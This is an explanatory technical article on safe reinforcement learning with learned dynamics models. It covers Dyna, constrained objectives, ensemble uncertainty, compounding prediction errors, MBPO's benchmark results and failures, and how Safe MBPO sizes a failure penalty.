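# Mixing real and simulated episodes in safe reinforcement learning with learned models

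## What is real, what is simulated, and what a learned model gets wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions work well. The agent may be the control program of a robot or a car, and its environment is whatever the program acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a torque for each motor) and receives a new state and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also do little or no damage while it is still learning. One family of methods tries to achieve this by having the agent learn a model of the environment from a modest amount of real experience and do most of its trial and error in that model.

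OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of its online introduction to reinforcement learning, explains the standard vocabulary. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In modern work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one run from a starting state to some end point, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Most algorithms discount the return, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from then on. Under the Bellman equation, a state's value is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. This lets the agent improve its value estimates from a single transition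 (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) without waiting for the episode to end.

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls this "learning from remembered transitions". A transition from a model has the same format as one from the environment, so the learner can train on a mixture of the two. The real share is the fraction of the mixture that comes from the environment.

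A plain reinforcement learner makes mistakes because its initial policy acts more or less at random and it discovers that a state is bad by going there. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory. If the arm is free to try anything, it may wreck itself or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. The number of mistakes also depends on how much experience the learner needs. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) points out that methods without a model need a great many interactions to converge, and that further exploration leads to a larger number of hazardous actions.

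### Dyna

Around 1990, Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a class of systems that learn from both real experience and hypothetical experience generated by a learned model. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the loop that a Dyna system repeats. The system first decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. It picks a state (the current one, if the experience is real), chooses an action with its policy, and gets the next state and reward from either the world or its model. If the experience was real, it updates the model. It then updates the value function and the policy in the same way for both kinds of experience.

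Sutton tested the loop on a 6-by-9 maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The system took $k$ simulated steps in its model for every real step, and he averaged the results over 100 runs for each of $k = 0$, 10 and 100. With $k = 100$, when about 1% of the steps were real, the system had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. It learned far more slowly with $k = 0$, and the policies he plotted half-way through the second trip show why. Without the model, the system had learned only the last move before the goal from its first trip, whereas with the model it had also used that trip to learn moves further back. By the end of the second trip, the learned moves would extend almost to the start.

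Sutton also tested what happens when the model goes out of date. In one experiment, the systems had 1,000 steps to learn a short path before he blocked it and opened a longer one. The original version of Dyna earned almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps. Two versions that instead used Q-learning, which stores a value for each pair of state and action, found the detour after about 800 steps. One of these also had an exploration bonus that grew with the square root of the time since the system had last tried an action. Only that version found a shortcut that Sutton opened later in a second experiment.

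The abstract of Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for "ofttimes incorrect world models". But a wrong turn in the paper's maze wasted only a few steps, and, as Sutton acknowledged, the maze was small enough for the system to visit every square and keep its model in a table. The exploration bonus also drew the system towards actions whose consequences were uncertain, which is unsafe where some actions can cause serious harm. Later methods more often penalise or discard the model's predictions where it is unsure.

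### What counts as real

In robotics, "simulation" normally means a hand-written physics engine. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as training a policy in such an engine while randomising the engine's physical parameters, then moving the policy onto the hardware. Building a fast and accurate engine takes a lot of work, and may not be possible for some problems, such as those with many contacts between bodies.

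In the literature that descends from Dyna, simulated experience comes instead from a learned model, a neural network or other regressor that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The model contains no physics beyond what it has learned from recorded transitions. A rollout is a stretch of simulated experience produced by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, with the policy choosing each action. The rollout length is the number of steps before the algorithm cuts it off, and Sutton's rollouts were one step long. Retraining the model on newly collected data is called a model refresh. Dyna refreshed its model after every real step, while later methods with large neural networks do so much less often.

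The "real" environment in most published tests is itself a hand-written simulator, typically the physics engine MuJoCo or Safety Gym, an OpenAI benchmark in which a simulated robot has to do a task while avoiding hazards. A violation is a forbidden or undesirable state that the agent reaches in the real environment, so a reported violation usually means that a simulated robot touched a simulated hazard. These tests are a fair way to compare algorithms, since the learned model has no access to the engine's equations, but they are weaker evidence about machines that wear out or have faulty sensors. Some tests do use hardware, such as the one Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, in which a small unicycle robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race from 11 minutes of data from the physical robot, and MuJoCo was used only for visualization.

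### Costs, limits and prices

To ask for safety, one has to say what it is. The usual formalism starts from the Markov decision process, the mathematical description of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each a number charged for an undesirable step, and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem is

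$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost (discounted in the theory, often a plain sum over the episode in practice) and $d$ is the cost limit. Keeping cost apart from reward spares the designer from guessing how many points a collision should lose.

A limit on expected cost still allows some failures. If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint and may go on crashing at that rate forever. This is sensible for a vacuum cleaner that bumps into chairs. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider it insufficient for a machine that breaks when it falls, and aim instead never to enter a failure state at all. In theory, this stricter aim is a special case of the constraint, because if costs cannot be negative, an expected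 cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. In practice, a learner estimates the expected cost from samples, and until the first accident the samples contain no failures to learn from. Some methods offer firm guarantees, such as safety filters, which replace an action judged unsafe with the nearest one judged safe, but these methods typically require extensive prior knowledge of the system or fail to scale to complicated ones.

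A method that ends with a safe policy may still violate the limit during training. Constrained Policy Optimization aims to respect the limit after every update, and Achiam and colleagues prove that the overshoot is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ restricts how far the policy may move in one update and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any single state. The bound is loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so even $\epsilon = 0.01$ permits an overshoot of 14. The algorithm kept close to the limits on the simulated walking robots of the original paper, but Jayant and Bhatnagar note that it failed to produce a policy within the limit on the harder tasks of Safety Gym.

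The commoner approach is simpler. It folds the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost:

$$L = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

The policy is trained to maximise $L$ at the current multiplier $\lambda$, which is then updated by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when cost is under it. (Jayant and Bhatnagar's equation 11 has a minus sign where the plus should be; their equations 4 and 10 give the version above.) Suppose a risky shortcut earns 10 extra points of reward and incurs 5 extra units of cost. The shortcut is worth taking only when $\lambda$ is below 2. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 per update, so it needs 14 updates to go from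 zero to above 2.

During those updates, the agent takes the shortcut. The penalty responds to violations, so it cannot prevent the early ones. It can also overshoot and swing back, and some researchers have borrowed techniques from industrial controllers to damp the oscillation. With a learned model, the penalty can rise in response to imagined violations instead of real ones, but this works only as well as the model predicts violations.

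### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model fitted to a few episodes will be accurate in some places and wildly off in others, and a single network gives no hint which is which. The standard remedy is a probabilistic ensemble, a handful of networks trained to predict the same thing. They differ in their random starting weights, and in many versions each also gets its own resampled copy of the data. Each network outputs a bell curve for the next state, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. For one state variable, training minimises

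$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2,$$

where $s'$ is the next state that actually occurred. The first term punishes a network for missing by more than its stated spread allows, and the second stops it from escaping punishment by stating an enormous spread everywhere.

An ensemble of probabilistic networks gives two separate signals. The width of each network's predicted distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment itself, such as a gust of wind. More data will not remove it. Disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. For example, five networks might predict a robot's speed one step ahead, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their means all lie between 1.00 and 1.02, the robot's state resembles the training data and the remaining spread is noise. If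 their means are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0, they average 1.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the forecast is nearly useless even though each network still predicts a standard deviation of only 0.1.

An agent can only keep a safety margin against aleatoric uncertainty, but it can respond to epistemic uncertainty by either avoiding the uncertain region or collecting data there. That choice is awkward because collecting data means visiting a region that may be unsafe. Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for model error. Frauenknecht and colleagues show an example where it tracks the true error well, with both low near the training data and high away from it, but they assume a model flexible enough to represent the environment. Disagreement will not reveal an error that all the networks share.

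### How small errors grow

A model that is good at predicting one step ahead can be bad at predicting fifty. Each prediction in a rollout becomes the input to the next, so every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly off. If each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply the existing error by a factor $g$ at each step, the total error after $h$ steps is $0.01 \times (1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{h-1})$.

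| Rollout length | $g = 0.9$ | $g = 1.0$ | $g = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 steps | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 steps | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 steps | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

If the state runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.16 is a nuisance, but an error of 11.6 makes the prediction meaningless. All three columns come from the same one-step model and differ only in the environment.

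Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found much the same pattern by experiment in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They trained networks on a small artificial system whose stability they could set with one parameter. When the system was stable, so that disturbances died out by themselves, the error did not compound and soon levelled off. Predictions degraded quickly as the system approached instability, and beyond that point the error diverged too fast to plot sensibly. Across their experiments, the environment's dynamics mattered more than the type of model or the details of its training, which suggests that a better network can only partly reduce the error. This matters for safety work because many of the machines that raise concern, such as balancing robots and drones, are unstable.

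Training makes compounding errors more harmful, because the policy learns to do whatever scores well in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can gain speed by leaning past its tipping point, training will push the policy towards leaning. Behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong is called model exploitation. It affects cost as well as reward, since a policy can learn to go through a hazard that is missing from the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues express the damage as a gap $C$, the most by which the real return can fall short of the return in the model. Their bound on $C$ depends on the worst mismatch between model and environment in the region where the algorithm uses the model, and on the number of steps it simulates. With a constant mismatch and no discounting, the sum in the bound is about 20 times larger for a horizon of 50 steps than for one of 10.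 An algorithm can therefore limit exploitation by shortening rollouts, or by using the model only where its epistemic uncertainty is low.

### Seeing far and predicting well

Shortening rollouts is the easy option, but it can hide a crash from the agent until it is too late to avoid it. Consider a car that drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If one step is a tenth of a second, a rollout of 10 steps covers at most 20 metres, so the crash first appears in a rollout when the wall is 20 metres away. By then the car is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that braking can no longer prevent the crash. The safety horizon, the number of steps the agent must look ahead to see an unavoidable failure coming, is 40 here. It depends on the machine and its surroundings, while the programmer chooses the rollout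 length. A braking car is fairly easy to predict, but in a balancing robot with the same safety horizon and the growth factor of 1.1 from the table, the error after 40 steps would be 4.4.

Short rollouts also distort the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost. If a real episode lasts 1,000 steps and collects 40 units of cost at an even rate, a 100-step rollout collects about 4. Because that is below a cost limit of 25, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Jayant and Bhatnagar warn of this underestimate.

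An algorithm needs long rollouts to foresee failures, but model error favors short ones. Two methods reduce this conflict without removing it. The algorithm can start short rollouts from many states in the replay buffer, so that together they cover the whole episode. It can also add a value function at the end of each rollout to account for everything after that point, but then it needs a good value function as well as a good model, and the value function has its own errors in states the agent has rarely visited. The severity of the conflict depends on the safety horizon and on how fast the system amplifies errors, neither of which the agent has measured at the start of training.

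## Short simulated rollouts from real states: Model-Based Policy Optimization

Many later methods for mixing real and simulated experience descend from Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO is a Dyna system that uses neural networks instead of Sutton's table. It differs from other neural-network methods of its time mainly in starting its rollouts from states the agent has already visited in the real environment. It simulates only a few steps from each state, and Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts. Several of the other methods began every rollout at the start of an episode, so the model had to stay accurate for the whole task, and their designers tested them on shortened versions of the standard benchmarks.

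### The training loop

The model is a probabilistic ensemble of seven networks, which predict the reward as well as the next state. Training then goes as follows:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and add the transition to the replay buffer.
3. Pick 400 states at random from that buffer. From each one, simulate $k$ steps with the current policy, choosing a network at random for each prediction, and put the results in a second buffer.
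4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on batches of stored transitions.
5. Return to step 2, and go back to step 1 at regular intervals.

Step 3 combines old states with new actions. Earlier, worse policies reached most of the states in the buffer, but the current policy chooses the simulated actions, so the agent can estimate where its current behaviour would lead from those states without revisiting them. Choosing a network at random makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one network.

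The updates in step 4 use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. SAC trains a critic, a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and an actor, which is the policy. The actor is trained to choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so an action that the critic rates one point above another should be about 2.7 times as likely. The agent explores through the randomness that this keeps in its behaviour. SAC can also learn from transitions that a different policy produced, which it must do here because the replay buffer is full of them.

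The original paper does not state what share of each training batch is real. Its pseudocode updates the policy on model data alone, but *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024), which rebuilds MBPO to test it, uses batches of 95% simulated and 5% real transitions. SAC on its own normally makes one update per real step, so with 20 updates per step, a 5% real share gives the learner as many real samples per step as SAC gets, plus 19 times as many simulated ones.

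### How long should a rollout be?

Janner and colleagues tried to answer this with a bound on the gap between the real return and the simulated one. For branched rollouts of $k$ steps, their bound simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

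- $\eta[\pi]$ is the expected discounted return of the new policy $\pi$ in the real environment.
- $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is the return under the branched scheme, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point and $\pi$ then acts in the model for $k$ steps.
- $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the policy that collected the data. It is the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state. This distance is 0 if the two policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.
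- $\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error, the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of outcomes. It is an average over the states that the old policy visits, taken at the worst time step.

The term with $\gamma^k$ accounts for the error from starting in the old policy's states, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The last term accounts for the model's error, which grows with every simulated step. There should therefore be a rollout length at which the two balance.

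The bound is best at $k=0$, with no simulated steps. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the term with $\gamma^k$ by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the last term by $(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, the increase is at least twice the decrease, even for a model with $\epsilon_m = 0$.

The problem comes from the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term. Because the proof makes no assumption about how well the model generalises, the bound has to allow for the model's error growing at twice the rate at which the policy moves away from the data. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a model on one policy's data, improving the policy further without retraining the model, and measuring the model's error on each new version of the policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

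They then replaced the worst case with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, which they estimate as $\epsilon_m$ plus $\epsilon_\pi$ times the measured rate of growth. Simplified in the same way, the new bound is

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

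Adding a simulated step to a rollout of length $k$ now helps whenever $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$, so at least one step is worthwhile if the model's error on the new policy is smaller than the change in the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is 11 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, and 69 steps if it is half.

With rewards of at most 1, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.05$, the bound at its best rollout length still allows a gap of about 1,690, but no policy can earn a return above 100, so these numbers guarantee nothing. Computing the bound also requires quantities that nobody measures during a normal training run. The bound does give a reason to expect short rollouts to help, though Janner and colleagues say it does not directly suggest an algorithm. They chose the rollout lengths in their experiments for each task.

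### The settings

Training runs in epochs of 1,000 real steps, and the appendix of *When to Trust Your Model* gives a schedule of rollout lengths for each task. The agent starts 400 rollouts per real step, so the number of simulated transitions per real transition is at most 400 times the rollout length.

| Task | Epochs | Rollout length $k$ | Simulated transitions per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
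| Inverted Pendulum | 15 | 1 | 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Walker2d | 300 | 1 | 400 |
| Hopper | 125 | 1 up to epoch 20, rising to 15 at epoch 100 | 400 to 6,000 |
| Ant | 300 | 1 up to epoch 20, rising to 25 at epoch 100 | 400 to 10,000 |
| Humanoid | 300 | 1 up to epoch 20, rising to 25 at epoch 300 | 400 to 10,000 |

The increase is linear, so Hopper's rollouts are 8 steps long at epoch 60. Starting short makes sense because the early model has been trained on little data. But the schedule depends only on the epoch number, so rollouts reach full length at epoch 100 even if the model is still poor. All rollouts in an epoch also have the same length, whether they pass through familiar or unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the networks in MBPO's ensemble could identify unfamiliar states, but MBPO uses the ensemble only to vary its predictions. The later methods MACURA and Infoprop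 stop rollouts where the networks disagree.

Other researchers have tried to replace these fixed settings. Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022), in *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, use a second reinforcement learner to adjust the rollout length during training. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a theoretical analysis that supports gradually raising the share of real data during training.

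The only interval the paper gives for retraining the ensemble is once per epoch, in its pseudocode. But the released code retrains it every 250 real steps, according to *Fair Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Comparisons with Explicit and Consistent Update Frequency*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The policy changes after every real step.

### What the model buys

The tests used MuJoCo as the "real" environment, with the standard 1,000-step tasks and five runs of each method per task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience on Hopper and 40 minutes on Walker2d. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods, which earlier model-based methods had often failed to match on the harder tasks.

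Part of this speed could have come from updating the policy more often. To test this, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper without a model but with as many updates per real step as MBPO. It learned slightly faster than ordinary SAC but much more slowly than MBPO, so the simulated data also contributed to the speed, at least on that task.

In experiments on Hopper with different rollout lengths, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and with 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. The success of single-step rollouts is a little surprising because they stay within one step of the real data, but they do let the critic learn the consequences of actions that the agent never took in those states.

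Short rollouts also seem to limit model exploitation. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is reassuring about reward on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about rare events such as falls, which a model can predict badly even when its average return is about right.

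### Nothing in it represents safety

MBPO has no cost function, cost limit or list of forbidden states. It maximises reward, and SAC deliberately randomises its actions in real steps as well as simulated ones. The nearest thing to a danger signal is the termination function, a hand-written rule for each environment that determines when an episode ends (on Hopper, when the robot has fallen). Users of the code repository *Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) are expected to supply this rule for any new environment. The rule gives the agent some outside knowledge about falling, but the only penalty for a fall is losing the reward the robot would have earned afterwards.

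That penalty for falling can be too small. Suppose a careful gait earns 1 point per step and never falls, while a faster one earns 1.2 points per step but has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the careful gait has a discounted return of 100 and the fast one about 109, so MBPO would select the fast gait even with a perfect model. A robot using that gait would fall in almost two thirds of its 1,000-step episodes.

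Rollout length is also a problem. The braking car has a safety horizon of 40 steps, so a one-step rollout would be too short to predict its crash. The warning would have to come from the critic, which learns to predict the crash only after real or simulated crashes have entered the data. MBPO does help in that an agent that learns from a tenth as many real steps has fewer opportunities to fall. But it does nothing to reduce the number of falls per step, so Safe MBPO, the next method, adds a penalty and a rule for rollout length.

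Another difficulty is that MBPO's policy changes after every step. The ICLR Blogposts article observes that engineers often prefer, for safety reasons, to deploy a fixed agent for some period and inspect it before allowing any change. The article tested updating both policy and model less often. With updates only every 1,000 steps, performance held up on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but fell on Hopper, and intervals of 5,000 steps or more hurt performance on every task tested. These experiments scaled the number of updates to match the interval but did not retune everything else.

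### Where it fails

MBPO's tasks came from OpenAI's Gym, one of two common benchmarks for simulated robots. The other, the DeepMind Control Suite, uses the same physics engine and also has hoppers, walkers and humanoids. By late 2024 MBPO had about a thousand citations, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had tried it on the DeepMind tasks. Computing time may be one reason. They estimate that six runs on each of six DeepMind tasks would take 104 days on a graphics processor with the original code, and about 4 days with their own faster version, which uses only one-step rollouts.

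With the same settings on both benchmarks, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On the 15 DeepMind tasks it usually did worse than SAC, and on six of them it never improved on the random policy it started from. MBPO without the simulated data is SAC, and SAC learned these tasks, so the simulated data must have caused the failures. A second Dyna-style algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, failed in the same way.

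Barkley and Fridovich-Keil went through the likely explanations:

- **Model error.** On the Gym tasks, the model's error on its own training data settled well below 25% of the size of the target. On the failing DeepMind tasks it stayed above 25%, and on the hopper tasks above 100%.
- **Tuning.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks. None gave consistently better performance, although some reduced the model error.
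- **A perfect model.** They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. This rescued some tasks, but on four of the six they tested MBPO still did not reliably learn faster than SAC.
- **Worn-out networks.** Networks that train for a long time on changing data can lose the ability to learn. Resetting the actor and critic at intervals helped on the quadruped tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still on most tasks.

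They concluded at the time that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it. They made an exception for DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined sequences in a compressed representation and does very well on the DeepMind tasks.

Ten months later, the same two researchers largely took back the first conclusion. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traces most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The networks predict the reward and the change in state together, as one list of numbers, without putting them on a common scale. Rewards in the DeepMind suite lie between 0 and 1, while state variables can be much larger. If the training loss were a plain squared error, a state variable of 10 that is 10% off would add 1 to the loss, while a reward of 0.5 predicted as 0 would add only 0.25. Training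 then mostly reduces the state errors, and the predicted rewards stay near zero.

If the true reward is 0.8 and the model predicts 0, a batch with a 5% real share has an average reward of 0.04. The critic then learns that no behaviour earns reward, so the policy gets no signal to improve and the agent keeps collecting data with near-random behaviour. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, scaling each model output separately corrected the predicted rewards and let the policy learn for the first time.

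The second detail is the common practice of predicting the change in the state instead of the next state. This usually helps because most variables change little in one step, but on the humanoid task it greatly inflated the networks' predicted variance. Predicting the next state directly removed most of the inflation.

Neither repair was enough alone, but together they lifted MBPO above SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks classified as failures in the follow-up, without hurting performance on Gym. The failure is therefore probably not a fundamental flaw of Dyna-style training. The two defects do not explain the perfect-model result, however, because a simulator has neither and still did not reliably beat SAC. The detailed diagnosis also rests on one humanoid task, although the repairs worked on four others, with six runs on each.

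For safety, the most relevant experiment tests two MBPO variants that screen simulated data by uncertainty. M2AC keeps the half of the transitions on which the networks agree most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA discards any transition above an uncertainty threshold. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran both on the humanoid standing task with one-step rollouts, and neither did better than random until the researchers repaired the model. The screening can miss the error because seven networks with the same badly scaled target can all learn the same wrong reward without disagreeing. The researchers did not retune either method extensively, so a different threshold might have done better.

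These experiments had no costs, but a model that predicts cost alongside the state could underestimate it in the same way. The consequences would be worse, because an underestimated cost makes a hazard look safe, while an underestimated reward makes the agent timid or idle. Violations are also rare in the data, so errors in predicting them add little to the training loss.

MBPO still fails on the two hopper tasks after the repairs. With the robot's contact sensor removed from the observations, it matched SAC on the standing task but not on the hopping one. A contact sensor reads zero until the foot lands and then jumps. When a network that can only output a single bell curve is unsure when the foot will land, it has to cover both possibilities, so it puts much of its probability on forces in between, which rarely occur. Collisions are similarly abrupt, and they are among the events a safe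 learner most needs to predict.

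## Looking ahead far enough to avoid a failure: Safe MBPO

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) adds an explicit penalty for failures, such as falls, to MBPO. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) work out how large the penalty must be for the best policy never to enter a forbidden state. The training loop is otherwise close to MBPO's, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the penalty.

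### States with no way back

The engineer first specifies the forbidden states, such as every state in which a robot's head touches the ground. Thomas and colleagues start here because engineers often know what counts as an accident, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a spike in a patient's blood glucose, even when they cannot write down the system's equations.

Avoiding forbidden states is not enough. The paper gives the example of a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. Thomas and colleagues call a state unsafe if it is either forbidden or irrecoverable, and safe otherwise. The engineer does not have to specify which states are irrecoverable, since that would require knowing the dynamics.

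They then assume there is some number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, the agent reaches a forbidden state within $H^*$ steps whatever it does. $H^*$ is the safety horizon, which was 40 steps for the braking car.

The assumption is reasonable for falls and collisions, but it is much less useful where failures develop slowly. A drone that has flown too far to return on its battery is already in an irrecoverable state, but it may stay in the air for another ten minutes. At ten decisions per second, $H^*$ would be 6,000.

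### How large the penalty has to be

SMBPO trains the agent on an altered problem in which an agent that enters a forbidden state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. The penalty $C$ must be large enough that any action leading to a safe state is worth more than any action leading to an unsafe one.

Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action and everything else goes as well as it can. It earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on, so its discounted return is at most

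$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If it takes a safe action instead, it can stay safe forever, and the worst it can do is earn the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The second number exceeds the first when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives the following thresholds. The last column is the total discounted penalty from the moment of the violation, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

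| $H^*$ | $\gamma^{H^*}$ | $C$ must exceed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.669 | 0.49 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty grows because discounting shrinks a distant failure while the agent keeps collecting rewards in the meantime. For the drone, $C$ would have to be about $10^{26}$, and no neural network could learn sensible values on that scale. (Counted strictly, the exponent should be $H^*+1$, because the unsafe action itself takes a step before the $H^*$ steps begin. This raises the thresholds for 10 and 100 steps only to 0.12 and 1.76.)

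Standard benchmarks already include this penalty in another form. Several of the robots receive an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step on which they have not fallen. Adding the same constant to every reward, including the reward in the trap, does not change which policy is best, so a bonus of $b$ with no penalty is equivalent to no bonus with $C = b$. The derivation adds a way to choose $C$.

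### When the same action can have different results

The derivation assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. If results are random, the penalty it gives can be too small. In the earlier example of two gaits, the fast one earned 1.2 points per step and had a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. If rewards range from 0 to 1.2 and $H^*$ is 10, the formula gives a $C$ of about 0.13. That lowers the value of the fast gait from about 109 to 108, which is still higher than the careful gait's 100. $C$ would have to be slightly above 1 before the agent chose the careful gait.

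In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, which they did not test. They call a choice of action $p$-irrecoverable if even the best policy would afterwards fail with probability at least $p$, and $p$-safe otherwise. The assumption of rapid failure becomes that, after any $p$-irrecoverable choice, the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is at least $q$, whatever the agent does. Comparing best and worst cases as before gives two conditions on $C$, of which the first is

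$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}.$$

The last step of this derivation divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, which is valid only if that quantity is positive. But the appendix also states that $q$ can never exceed $p$, which would make the quantity negative. In that case, no penalty is large enough when rewards are between 0 and 1.

The argument does hold in environments with a gap, where every choice is either nearly harmless or nearly certain to end badly. In these environments $q$ can be far above $p$, contrary to the appendix. With $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.9$, $H = 10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ must exceed about 0.23. Many real risks have no such gap. For instance, a car's chance of skidding on ice rises gradually with its speed.

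*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) approaches the same problem differently. It considers undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. It looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise its probability of ending in an unsafe state. This penalty is essentially $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D/\kappa$, where $D$ is the largest expected number of steps any policy needs to finish the task and $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. $\kappa$ is 1 when nothing is random and near 0 when the outcome is mostly luck. For rewards between $-1$ and 0 and $D = 50$, the penalty is 50 when $\kappa = 1$ and 500 when $\kappa = 0.1$.

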